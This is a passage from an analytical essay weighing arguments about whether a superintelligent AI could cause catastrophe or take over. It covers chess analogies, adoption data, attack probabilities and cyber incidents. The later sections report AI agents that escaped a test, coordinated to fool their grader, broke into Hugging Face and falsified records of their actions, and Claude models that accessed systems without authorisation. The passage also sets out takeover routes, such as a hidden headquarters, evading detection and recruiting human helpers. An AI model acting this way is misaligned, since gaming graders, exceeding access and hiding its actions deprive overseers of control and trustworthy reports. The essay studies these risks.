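Chess offers some evidence about contests between unequal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo and values a pawn at about 200 points. Players usually count a queen as nine pawns, so at that rate it would be worth 1,800 points, and a program that gave one away would play like a 1,700-rated club player. In practice the handicap can matter much less. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, rated around 2,100 on the website Lichess, beat Stockfish when it started without a rook but was "crushed" by LeelaQueenOdds, which starts without its queen. Another commenter's explanation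 was that a side that is hopelessly behind does better by setting problems its particular opponent will get wrong than by following perfect play.

So skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, at least against a good amateur, which makes Lee's point about resources weaker than it first looks. But superhuman skill is not enough by itself, since Stockfish lost with the smaller handicap. An AI would need to be good at beating people from a losing position, and it could not practise a takeover thousands of times.

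Lee also objects that people facing a rogue AI could ask other AIs for help, just as a person who does not want to lose to a chess program can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs protects nobody if they coordinate against humans. The size of the first system's lead also matters. Lee expects it to be small, while *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, cites the board game Go, where AI went in a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But a Go program can learn by playing against itself, and a system cannot learn to run a war or an election in the same way.

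The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the world's complexity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the less people understand a domain, the more room a better mind has to surprise them. Extra intelligence is useless in noughts and crosses, where a person can learn every possibility, but it could help a great deal in biology. Lee argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict, however intelligent. Both can be right, because a complicated game gives a better player more good moves to find but also gives a good plan more ways to fail. In backgammon, the stronger player usually wins a long match but often loses a single game because of the dice. A takeover attempt is more like the single game if failing would expose it.

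A reader at Understanding AI replied that an AI would not have to predict everything, since fast control can make up for poor prediction. The systems that hold the plasma in a fusion reactor are not very sophisticated, but they correct it faster than it can escape. This is a good answer for an AI working inside computer networks, where it can see a result and respond within milliseconds, but it helps much less when the AI has to wait days for a courier.

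### Catastrophe and takeover

An AI could cause a catastrophe if a single route worked once, even if the people helping it did not know what they were helping with. It would not need to surpass the rest of civilisation at anything, as long as some weakness in civilisation's defences could lead to mass harm. Whether such weaknesses exist depends on facts about networks, laboratories and people that the five premises do not include. The premises do show that people's safety would not depend on the AI lacking a body.

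Bostrom, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky all accept that an internet connection is enough only to begin a takeover, and that lasting control requires control of physical production. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI eventually builds its own physical infrastructure, and in Karnofsky's, the AIs' headquarters has factories. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that a sufficiently powerful system with any "medium-bandwidth channel" to the world would easily reach overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure".

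The AI would then have to build up its physical base while people could still destroy it. Karnofsky suggests that a headquarters could acquire enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. But a small country already has a population and recognised borders, whereas the headquarters would have to stay hidden until it was strong enough to deter anyone. Its electricity use could reveal it. One reader at Understanding AI asked whether a superintelligence could manage with existing supplies or would spend a decade fighting for planning approval for another 100 gigawatts. Bostrom's slower political route would avoid that problem, because an AI that gained control of a government would also get the country's power stations and the people who run them.

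## The view that adoption, more than capability, sets the effect

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor start from how long inventions take to have an effect, and predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. By "normal" they mean that people can treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they compare AI with electricity and the internet.

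### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence focus on intelligence when what matters is power, which they define in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay as "the ability to modify one's environment". They attribute people's growing power to tools rather than better brains, much as Lee did with the time traveller. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI system with people who use AI rather than with an unaided person. On that comparison, they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent.

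Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside the system. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concludes that an AI could not overcome such limits just by improving its own design. This is plainly true of some of them. For example, a chatbot that becomes ten times better at chemistry does not gain any more access to a laboratory.

Other limits are easier for a more capable system to get around. A password doesn't stop an AI that can steal or bypass it, and a spending limit does little if an AI can persuade an employee to raise it. The AIs Karnofsky imagines gain power in these ways. The comparison with AI-assisted people also assumes that their AI works for them and that the people contribute something. But a person who overrules a strong chess program usually makes its play worse. The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but it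 leaves open how easily an AI could turn intelligence into power.

### From a method to a changed industry

Narayanan's World Bank slides add a fourth stage, adaptation, to the sequence of invention, product and adoption. In software, for example, the invention is the large language model and the product might be a code editor with AI built in. Some people then adopt the editor to make simple apps, but organisations and habits still have to adapt to what is now possible.

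Users have to learn what a tool is good for, and adapting to it may require new laws or agreement among many organisations. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious. A better language model would not remove that kind of delay.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

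That figure is good evidence that access and use are different things, but what happened next suggests that the gap between them can close quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, switched to a thinking model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything, and use reportedly rose dramatically. A product change is less likely to remove a delay caused by a regulator or a hospital's insurer.

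### Fields where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in safety-critical work, where a failure could injure or kill someone. The New Lines Institute (2026) agrees in a policy report that the difficulty of using machine learning in such work has sharply limited its productive impact and will continue to limit it. Hospitals provide some evidence for this. In October 2026, the technology chiefs of several American health systems described AI uses they still would not deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*).

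Surveys can hide this caution. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that this use includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

The two authors use Epic's sepsis tool to show why caution is sensible, but it also shows that a safety-critical field can adopt a tool too quickly. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had put it into use since 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review it first, and no formal system monitored how well it worked at different sites. Medical AI has no single regulatory pathway, as Stanford Medicine (2025)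 explains, and the FDA's authority does not cover many of the systems that help doctors make decisions, so FDA review cannot delay their adoption.

Armies have a strong reason to adopt AI faster. The White House wants to "aggressively adopt" it throughout the US military, but Jake Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* (GovAI, 2026) found organisational, technical and operational barriers. Steckler drew on experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with defence officials, members of the Ukrainian armed forces and others. Steckler also notes that cheap, semi-autonomous drones are already reshaping the battlefield in Ukraine. A country at war may accept a failure rate that a peacetime procurement office would reject, so an adoption lag measured in peacetime may not persist in a crisis.

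Competition can have a similar effect in business. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the average pace of adoption but wrong about the few organisations that adopt AI first.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

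The best regular measure of AI use by US businesses is the Census Bureau's survey of a nationally representative sample of firms, conducted every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the results for the six months to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, uses additional questions and counts the same businesses by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business figures with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about their own use. The latest figure comes from a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, as reported by TechInformed.

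| Who answered | Period | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, each counted once | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17 to 20 per cent | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Businesses, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 per cent | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals, about generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41 per cent | Allen |
| Businesses, each counted once | April to June 2026 | Just over 21 per cent | TechInformed |

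The employment-weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. Individuals may report more use than firms partly because an employee can use a chatbot even if the firm doesn't consider itself an AI user. None of these figures measures how much work AI does, so a builder who asks a chatbot to draft one invoice may count as much as a bank that has automated its customer service.

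Comparisons over time also need care, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the bureau had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and then began asking about "any of its business functions". It therefore now counts work such as accounting and marketing, and part of the rise since then may come from the new wording. Under the old wording, the adoption rate grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen.

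Firms have become better at predicting their own use. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by only 14 per cent. By late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI six months later, which was close to what happened. In the Census working paper, firms expected the share to rise from 18 to 22 per cent in six months. If that rate of growth continued, more than half of American businesses would be using AI within about three years. The prediction that transformation will take decades must therefore depend on how deeply firms use AI, not on how many use it at all.

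AI use has also spread fastest so far in desk work, which bears on the question of physical danger. Information, professional services, education and finance lead by a wide margin, while farming, transport and construction lag behind, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why heavy use can have small measured effects

Even if many people use AI, the economic effect can be small if each uses it for only a little of their work. Narayanan's slides present estimates that about 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but that it assists only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If each assisted hour became 25 per cent more productive, the gain for the whole economy would be between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. Ordinary changes in growth could easily hide an effect of that size.

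The effect could grow quickly, so even if it is small today, it could be much larger in five years. By the same calculation, if AI assisted 20 per cent of working hours and made each of them 50 per cent more productive, overall productivity would rise by 10 per cent.

Saving time on a task also does little good if most of the delay comes from something else. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and researchers spend two of them finding the molecule. An AI that found it instantly would shorten the wait by only a fifth, because the clinical trials would take as long as before. Some gains also cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that competitors in law and scientific research use AI against one another without producing much more that society values. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions,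 neither client is better off.

Employment figures up to 2026 fit this account. The journalist Derek Thompson criticises Kapoor and Narayanan's position on safety but accepts their view of the labour market. He notes that growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan report this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. These national figures are good evidence that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about the future, because the early years of a fast transformation would also look like this.

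### The position in November 2026

The two authors expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so poor results from a new model would not confirm their view, and a breakthrough would not refute it. They made this point after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues now say outright that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They describe a chart with two axes, which show how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to it. Many company chiefs and some of AI's strongest critics are high on the first axis and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules are low on the first and high on the second. The three authors place themselves high on both, in what they call the missing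 quadrant.

They treat obstacles as something to reform as well as forecast. For example, they ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could make drug trials faster. The prediction of slow change is therefore less secure, because the delays will shrink if reformers succeed.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make these obstacles irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This shows that the agents were weak at open-ended research, but one round of tests is little guide to a field that changes within months.

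Even very capable AI would face some delays, since nobody can observe a drug's five-year effects in less than five years. Other delays come from people's habits and how existing firms are organised, but a new company that uses AI for nearly everything would have no old routines to change, and an AI developer can use its own model on the day it is ready. The case that adoption will take decades is strongest where its speed depends on customers, regulators or human biology, and weakest in software and AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

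### Whether slow adoption delays harm

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the dangers of deliberate AI misuse need not take decades to arrive, even if AI's benefits do. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

A malfunctioning agent may also be able to cause harm before AI is widely adopted. Torreggiani and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One company had given the agents tools and a task, and no industry had reorganised itself around them.

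Slow adoption protects people from harms that depend on widespread use. An AI cannot misdirect a power grid it has no connection to, or give bad orders to a ministry that does not consult it. This protection is greatest against a gradual takeover in which people hand over control of factories, weapons and government offices, and smallest against a single attack, which could cause a catastrophe without any handover.

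### When one success is enough

A business wants a tool to work nearly every time. Someone trying to do harm may be content to fail repeatedly, as long as one attempt works. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1−p)^n

If p is 5 per cent, the probability that sixty attempts in a row all fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 95 per cent. Most businesses would have no use for a model that fails 95 per cent of the time, but it would be very useful to an attacker willing to make many attempts.

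The result depends heavily on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 0.1 per cent, sixty attempts give about a 6 per cent chance of at least one success, and reaching 95 per cent takes roughly 3,000 attempts. The probability must also refer to the harm in question, because a 5 per cent chance of locking a dentist's files can't be used to estimate the chance of shutting down a national grid.

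The assumption that attempts are independent matters just as much. In every row below, the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in sixty attempts ranges from 5 to 95 per cent.

| What links the attempts | At least one success in 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they are independent | 95 per cent |
| There is an even chance that the method cannot work at all; otherwise each attempt has a 10 per cent chance | 50 per cent |
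| Each failure lets defenders cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 40 per cent |
| Each failure brings a 20 per cent risk that the authorities stop the attacker for good | 21 per cent |
| All the targets rely on one defence, which has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty | 5 per cent |

The arrangement in the last row is dangerous, even though it looks the safest. If sixty hospitals rely on the same security program and it has a flaw, the attacker can break into all sixty. The average number of break-ins is three, the same as for independent attempts, but the attacker gets into either every hospital or none. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to another, unless every hospital in the region has lost its computers too. A shared defence makes the attacker less likely to break into any hospital, but makes a catastrophe more likely if the attack succeeds.

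Detection protects well against a single attacker who has to stop after being caught, but less well against many attackers who work separately, since arresting one leaves the others free.

The odds can favour the defenders when an AI attempts a lasting takeover. An AI that has to prepare in secret must avoid discovery every day, because the authorities may need to find it only once. If it had an independent 1 per cent chance of being discovered each day, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. The argument that one success is enough therefore works much better for a catastrophe than for a takeover. It would apply to a takeover only if the AI could put itself beyond the authorities' reach with one success, such as copying itself to servers that nobody could find.

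### Defenders with the same tools

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to concerns about misuse by arguing that defenders can adopt AI too. Their example is fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long been able to search for security flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool because companies used them to find and repair flaws in their own products. The companies also had deeper access than attackers to the systems they were testing.

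This history shows that publishing a powerful tool for finding flaws need not leave attackers permanently ahead, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents. A fuzzer only finds a flaw, and a person has to work out how to exploit it, whereas an agent can attempt the whole break-in. Also, once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the repair, and every hospital or school that uses the program has to install it.

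The two authors do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that early internet worms briefly gave attackers a large advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now. They propose building resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Resilience for computer networks includes using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals and schools as well as technology companies, and paying outsiders who report flaws. Resilience against biological attacks includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

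Some of these measures reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, while others limit the damage when it does. The Ukrainian utility workers who bypassed their computers in 2015 restored power within hours, even though they had not prevented the break-in. Limiting damage this way works whether the attacker is a person or an AI, but it helps less against an epidemic, where many people could die before a vaccine was ready.

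Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restricting AI models because they think restrictions give defenders little time. They argue that adversaries can match the leading models within months, and that a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo the policy. Even a few months can matter, though, if defenders use them to repair the flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that holding a model back may help in the short run.

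Resilience depends on legislatures, agencies, hospitals and local councils changing what they do, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that organisations change slowly. They also concede that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". A hospital that needs years to approve a diagnostic tool may also need years to replace an insecure computer system, while its attackers can switch to a better model in an afternoon.

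## How much damage can be done through computers alone

Claim B holds that an AI can do grave harm only through machines it controls. Human attackers have already caused physical effects through other people's equipment, so B cannot be true of all physical harm. It might still be true of grave harm if the owners always recover before much harm is done. So far, recovery has taken anywhere from hours to months.

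### Attacks on physical equipment

For his essay in Understanding AI, Lee consulted Matthew Middelsteadt, who studies AI and computer security at the Mercatus Center, a research institute. Middelsteadt picked three computer attacks with physical effects as the most significant of the previous 15 years.

| Attack | Target | Physical effect | Recovery | People on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 | Control computers at Iran's Natanz uranium plant | About 1,000 ruined centrifuges and slower enrichment | Months | Technicians replaced the broken machines |
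| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | Control systems of regional electricity distributors | About 200,000 people without power | A few hours | Crews drove to substations and worked the switches by hand |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The company's billing systems | No fuel through the pipeline, then brief shortages | About five days | Staff stopped the pipeline themselves and later restarted it |

Recovery took longest after the only attack that broke machinery. The Iranian technicians had to install new centrifuges, whereas the Ukrainian crews found their equipment intact. The Ukrainian distributors' control centres took much longer to restore than the power supply, and were still not fully working two months later. The Colonial attackers never touched the pumps. The company stopped the fuel as a precaution, and drivers who rushed to fill their tanks made the shortages worse.

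Stuxnet also shows the limits of the air gap that Lee recommends. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but the worm reached them anyway because people still have to carry files and equipment into an isolated plant. Isolation probably ruled out most attackers. People suspected the US or Israeli government, and few others had the resources for such an attack in 2010. An AI would also need a person to carry something across the gap.

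In 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya, which spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and kept most of its cargo moving by hand in the meantime.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The accident resembled the earlier example of sixty hospitals that all rely on one security program. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to restart many machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover. An attacker could have made this much worse by erasing backups or crashing the machines again as soon as they restarted.

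### What AI agents have broken into

AI agents have caused much less damage than these human attackers, but in several cases nobody had asked them to attack anything real. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved the most agents. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software and retrieve data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

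METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were looking for a general way to fool the program that graded them, and they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

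The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the rest. Karnofsky had left open why AI systems would ever work together against people. In this case, hundreds of agents worked together against their developer's rules because a test was badly built.

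The agents were trying to get a passing score rather than power, and the activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. They also put a lot of effort into concealing what they did. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR assessed contained falsified records of an agent's actions, though always on a small scale. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had too much material to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

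Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic did not find one case, from January 2026, until August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found no others as severe in a wider scan of 481 million transcripts.

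Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and accessed data that the owner had restricted or charged for. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

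*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the summer's cases involved only basic methods, and they show careless testing and weak security at the targets more than exceptional skill. But weak security is common, and a seven-month delay in noticing a break-in would give an AI with worse aims plenty of time to do damage.

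### The hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides better evidence about skill by testing advanced models on "cyber ranges", or simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version became the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs physical equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

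AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find, but this one had none that the designers knew of. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the times and costs.

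| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, so how many networks an attacker can try would no longer depend on how many skilled people it can hire.

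Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the result. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

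The absence of defenders is the most important of these limits for physical harm. Someone who wants to black out a country must stay hidden in many networks until everything is ready, while a thief may need only a few unobserved hours. An office network also differs from the machinery of a power station. The result on the simulated industrial system is more relevant to that machinery, but it came from a weaker model with a success rate of 30 per cent.

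Safeguards may not keep attackers from getting this ability for long. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision. In AISI's 2025 tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. The gaps were smaller in later tests, though AISI warns that those results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of the models' skill, since they might do better with more time or better tools. But they could do worse against real companies, because a good security team could stop a model that succeeds every time on an unmonitored network.

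### A six-billion-dollar theft

An attack can also be very costly without stopping any machines. On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, puts the loss at more than $6.3 billion. This one company's loss is over half the White House estimate of the damage from NotPetya. The FBI blamed a hacking group that works for the North Korean state.

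The theft did serious damage but fell well short of a catastrophe. The New Indian Express's *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026) reports that Binance was covering the losses with company funds. A smaller exchange might have collapsed and left its customers with the loss.

Stolen money can still lead to physical harm. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that, according to US agencies, such thefts have become a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons programmes. This weakens Lee's premise that a rogue AI would lack resources. The Binance haul is more than 100 times the paper fortune of Truth Terminal, the language model that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. Spending the money is harder than stealing it, though. The FBI published the addresses holding the money and urged exchanges to block it, and the hackers spent days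 moving it through thousands of transactions. North Korea also has a government, an army and factories to spend it on, whereas an AI would have to find sellers.

### Whether a thousand times more would be a nuisance

We can use Lee's own list to test his claim that such attacks would remain a nuisance. Each kind happened once in about 15 years. At 100 times that rate, there would be roughly seven of each kind every year, each 10 times as damaging as the original.

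He is right about power cuts if the attacks are spread out. Seven blackouts a year that each cut off 2 million people for four hours would cause 56 million person-hours without electricity. Americans already lose about five hours each in a typical year, mostly because of storms, or about 1.7 billion person-hours in total. Even if all the attacks hit the United States, they would add roughly 3 per cent to that.

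The same calculation gives a very different result for pipelines. If a shutdown ten times as bad as Colonial's lasted 50 days, seven such shutdowns a year would keep a major pipeline closed almost all the time. This would not threaten human survival, because governments could ration fuel and move more of it by ship and lorry, but most people would consider it more than a nuisance.

So far there is more evidence that AI makes familiar cyberattacks faster and cheaper than that it makes each one more damaging. In September 2026 software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models and software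 designed by security testers, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

Defenders are getting faster too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, notes that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more at first because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. The agency forecasts in *Cyber chief* that AI-powered attacks will reach British critical infrastructure within two years.

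The weak point in Lee's argument is that his multipliers include the number and size of attacks but not whether they happen at the same time. Suppose a region has 50 repair crews, and each can restore two substations a day. If attackers disable 20 substations, the crews need about five hours. If they disable 2,000 at once, the last customers wait 20 days for power. A hundred attacks on 20 substations each would do the same total damage, but if they came days apart, no outage would last more than about five hours.

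### What turns an outage into mass death

When a power cut kills people, it is usually because it outlasts their reserves of warmth, clean water, medicine and fuel for hospital generators. Delay can also kill on a smaller scale. In 2024 a ransomware attack stopped a company from processing blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later concluded that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death.

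In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas left about 10 million people without power, some for several days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold. That is about one death for every 40,000 people who lost power. At the same rate, an outage that affected 200 million people, a thousand times as many as in Ukraine, would kill about 5,000.

This estimate could easily be too low. Unlike Texas, a country that had lost power everywhere could not call on neighbouring states for food, water and repair crews. The harm also grows abruptly once a grid fails completely. The Texas operators cut off millions of customers to save the rest of the system, which they said had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. But an outage of the same length would kill fewer people in warm weather.

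Manual operation is the best protection when the equipment still works. It depends on enough staff knowing how to run a substation or a water plant without computers, and a company that has automated those jobs may no longer employ such people. Manual operation also does little for services that exist mainly as software, such as payments and delivery scheduling, though Maersk's staff showed that people can improvise for a while.

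Repair is much slower if an attack destroys equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take two years or more. A country can replace a few from stock or by borrowing from its neighbours, but not hundreds. So an attack that physically damaged many transformers would be far more dangerous than one that switched off the same number. Stuxnet proves that malware can break machines, but it broke one kind of machine in one plant, after long preparation by people who knew the plant well.

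That need for local knowledge is the main obstacle to a simultaneous attack. Utilities use different equipment and layouts, and some of their most important controls are on isolated networks. An attacker would have to study each utility and remain undetected in all of them until the chosen day, because the first discovery would alert the others. AI reduces the labour, since thousands of copies could study thousands of utilities at once. It helps less with avoiding detection, because an attacker hiding in 500 networks could be caught in any of them. Equipment or software shared by many utilities would make a simultaneous attack much easier, as the CrowdStrike accident showed for ordinary computers.

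### From serious damage to extinction

Attackers can do serious damage without acting in the physical world. NotPetya and the Binance theft each cost billions of dollars, and the attackers owned none of the equipment they used. The Zero Energy results suggest that an AI agent could already do much of the technical work for this kind of attack, at least against a company that isn't monitoring its network.

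A catastrophe through computers alone is possible, but no attack has come close to one. It would take a long outage over a wide area, and probably broken equipment or repeated attacks that undid the repairs. None of this requires the AI to own machines, so B gives little protection here. The main protections are the variety of the equipment, the crews who can run it by hand, and the chance of catching the attacker early. AI is making attacks easier, and the defences will weaken if utilities replace their crews with software.

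Causing damage is different from taking over, because most of these attacks take control away from the owner without giving it to the attacker. The intruders in Ukraine could cut the power, but they could not run the country's electricity supply once crews had bypassed the computers. An AI that shut down a grid for long might also cut off its own servers. It would gain more from threatening an attack than from carrying one out, but a threat works only if officials give in. Hijacked robots could change this if there were enough of them.

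Extinction through infrastructure attacks alone is very unlikely. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and many of them grow their own food. To kill everyone, an AI would have to use computers to gain access to something deadlier than a power cut, such as nuclear weapons or a biology laboratory. In most laboratories, it would also need people to do the work.

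## Whether people would act on an AI's behalf

People do things every day for strangers who pay, ask nicely or lie to them, but very few would join a stranger's secret plot. In Understanding AI, Lee doubted that an AI could find loyal co-conspirators, but his opponents' arguments mostly rely on help that is easier to get. There are four kinds of help, which require different things of the people who provide them.

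| Kind of help | What the helper has to accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid errand | An ordinary job for an unknown customer | Photographing a shop front |
| Help under deception | A false story about who is asking, or why | Forwarding parcels for a company that does not exist |
| Help from attachment or belief | Some personal cost, for an AI or a cause the helper cares about | Campaigning to keep a chatbot running |
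| Sustained secret conspiracy | Crime, danger and months of lying to friends and family | Knowingly helping to build a weapon |

Karnofsky's scenario of a hidden AI headquarters requires the fourth kind of help, because the people listed as its owners would have to keep the secret. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds blackmail, which could be used to force people to give any of the four kinds. But someone who is being blackmailed has a reason to go to the police that a well-paid helper doesn't have.

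### Errands for money

AI agents can already advertise for human workers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software search people's profiles, post jobs and pay for the work. Its *Hire humans for any task* page advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that is weak evidence of how much work people do through the site.

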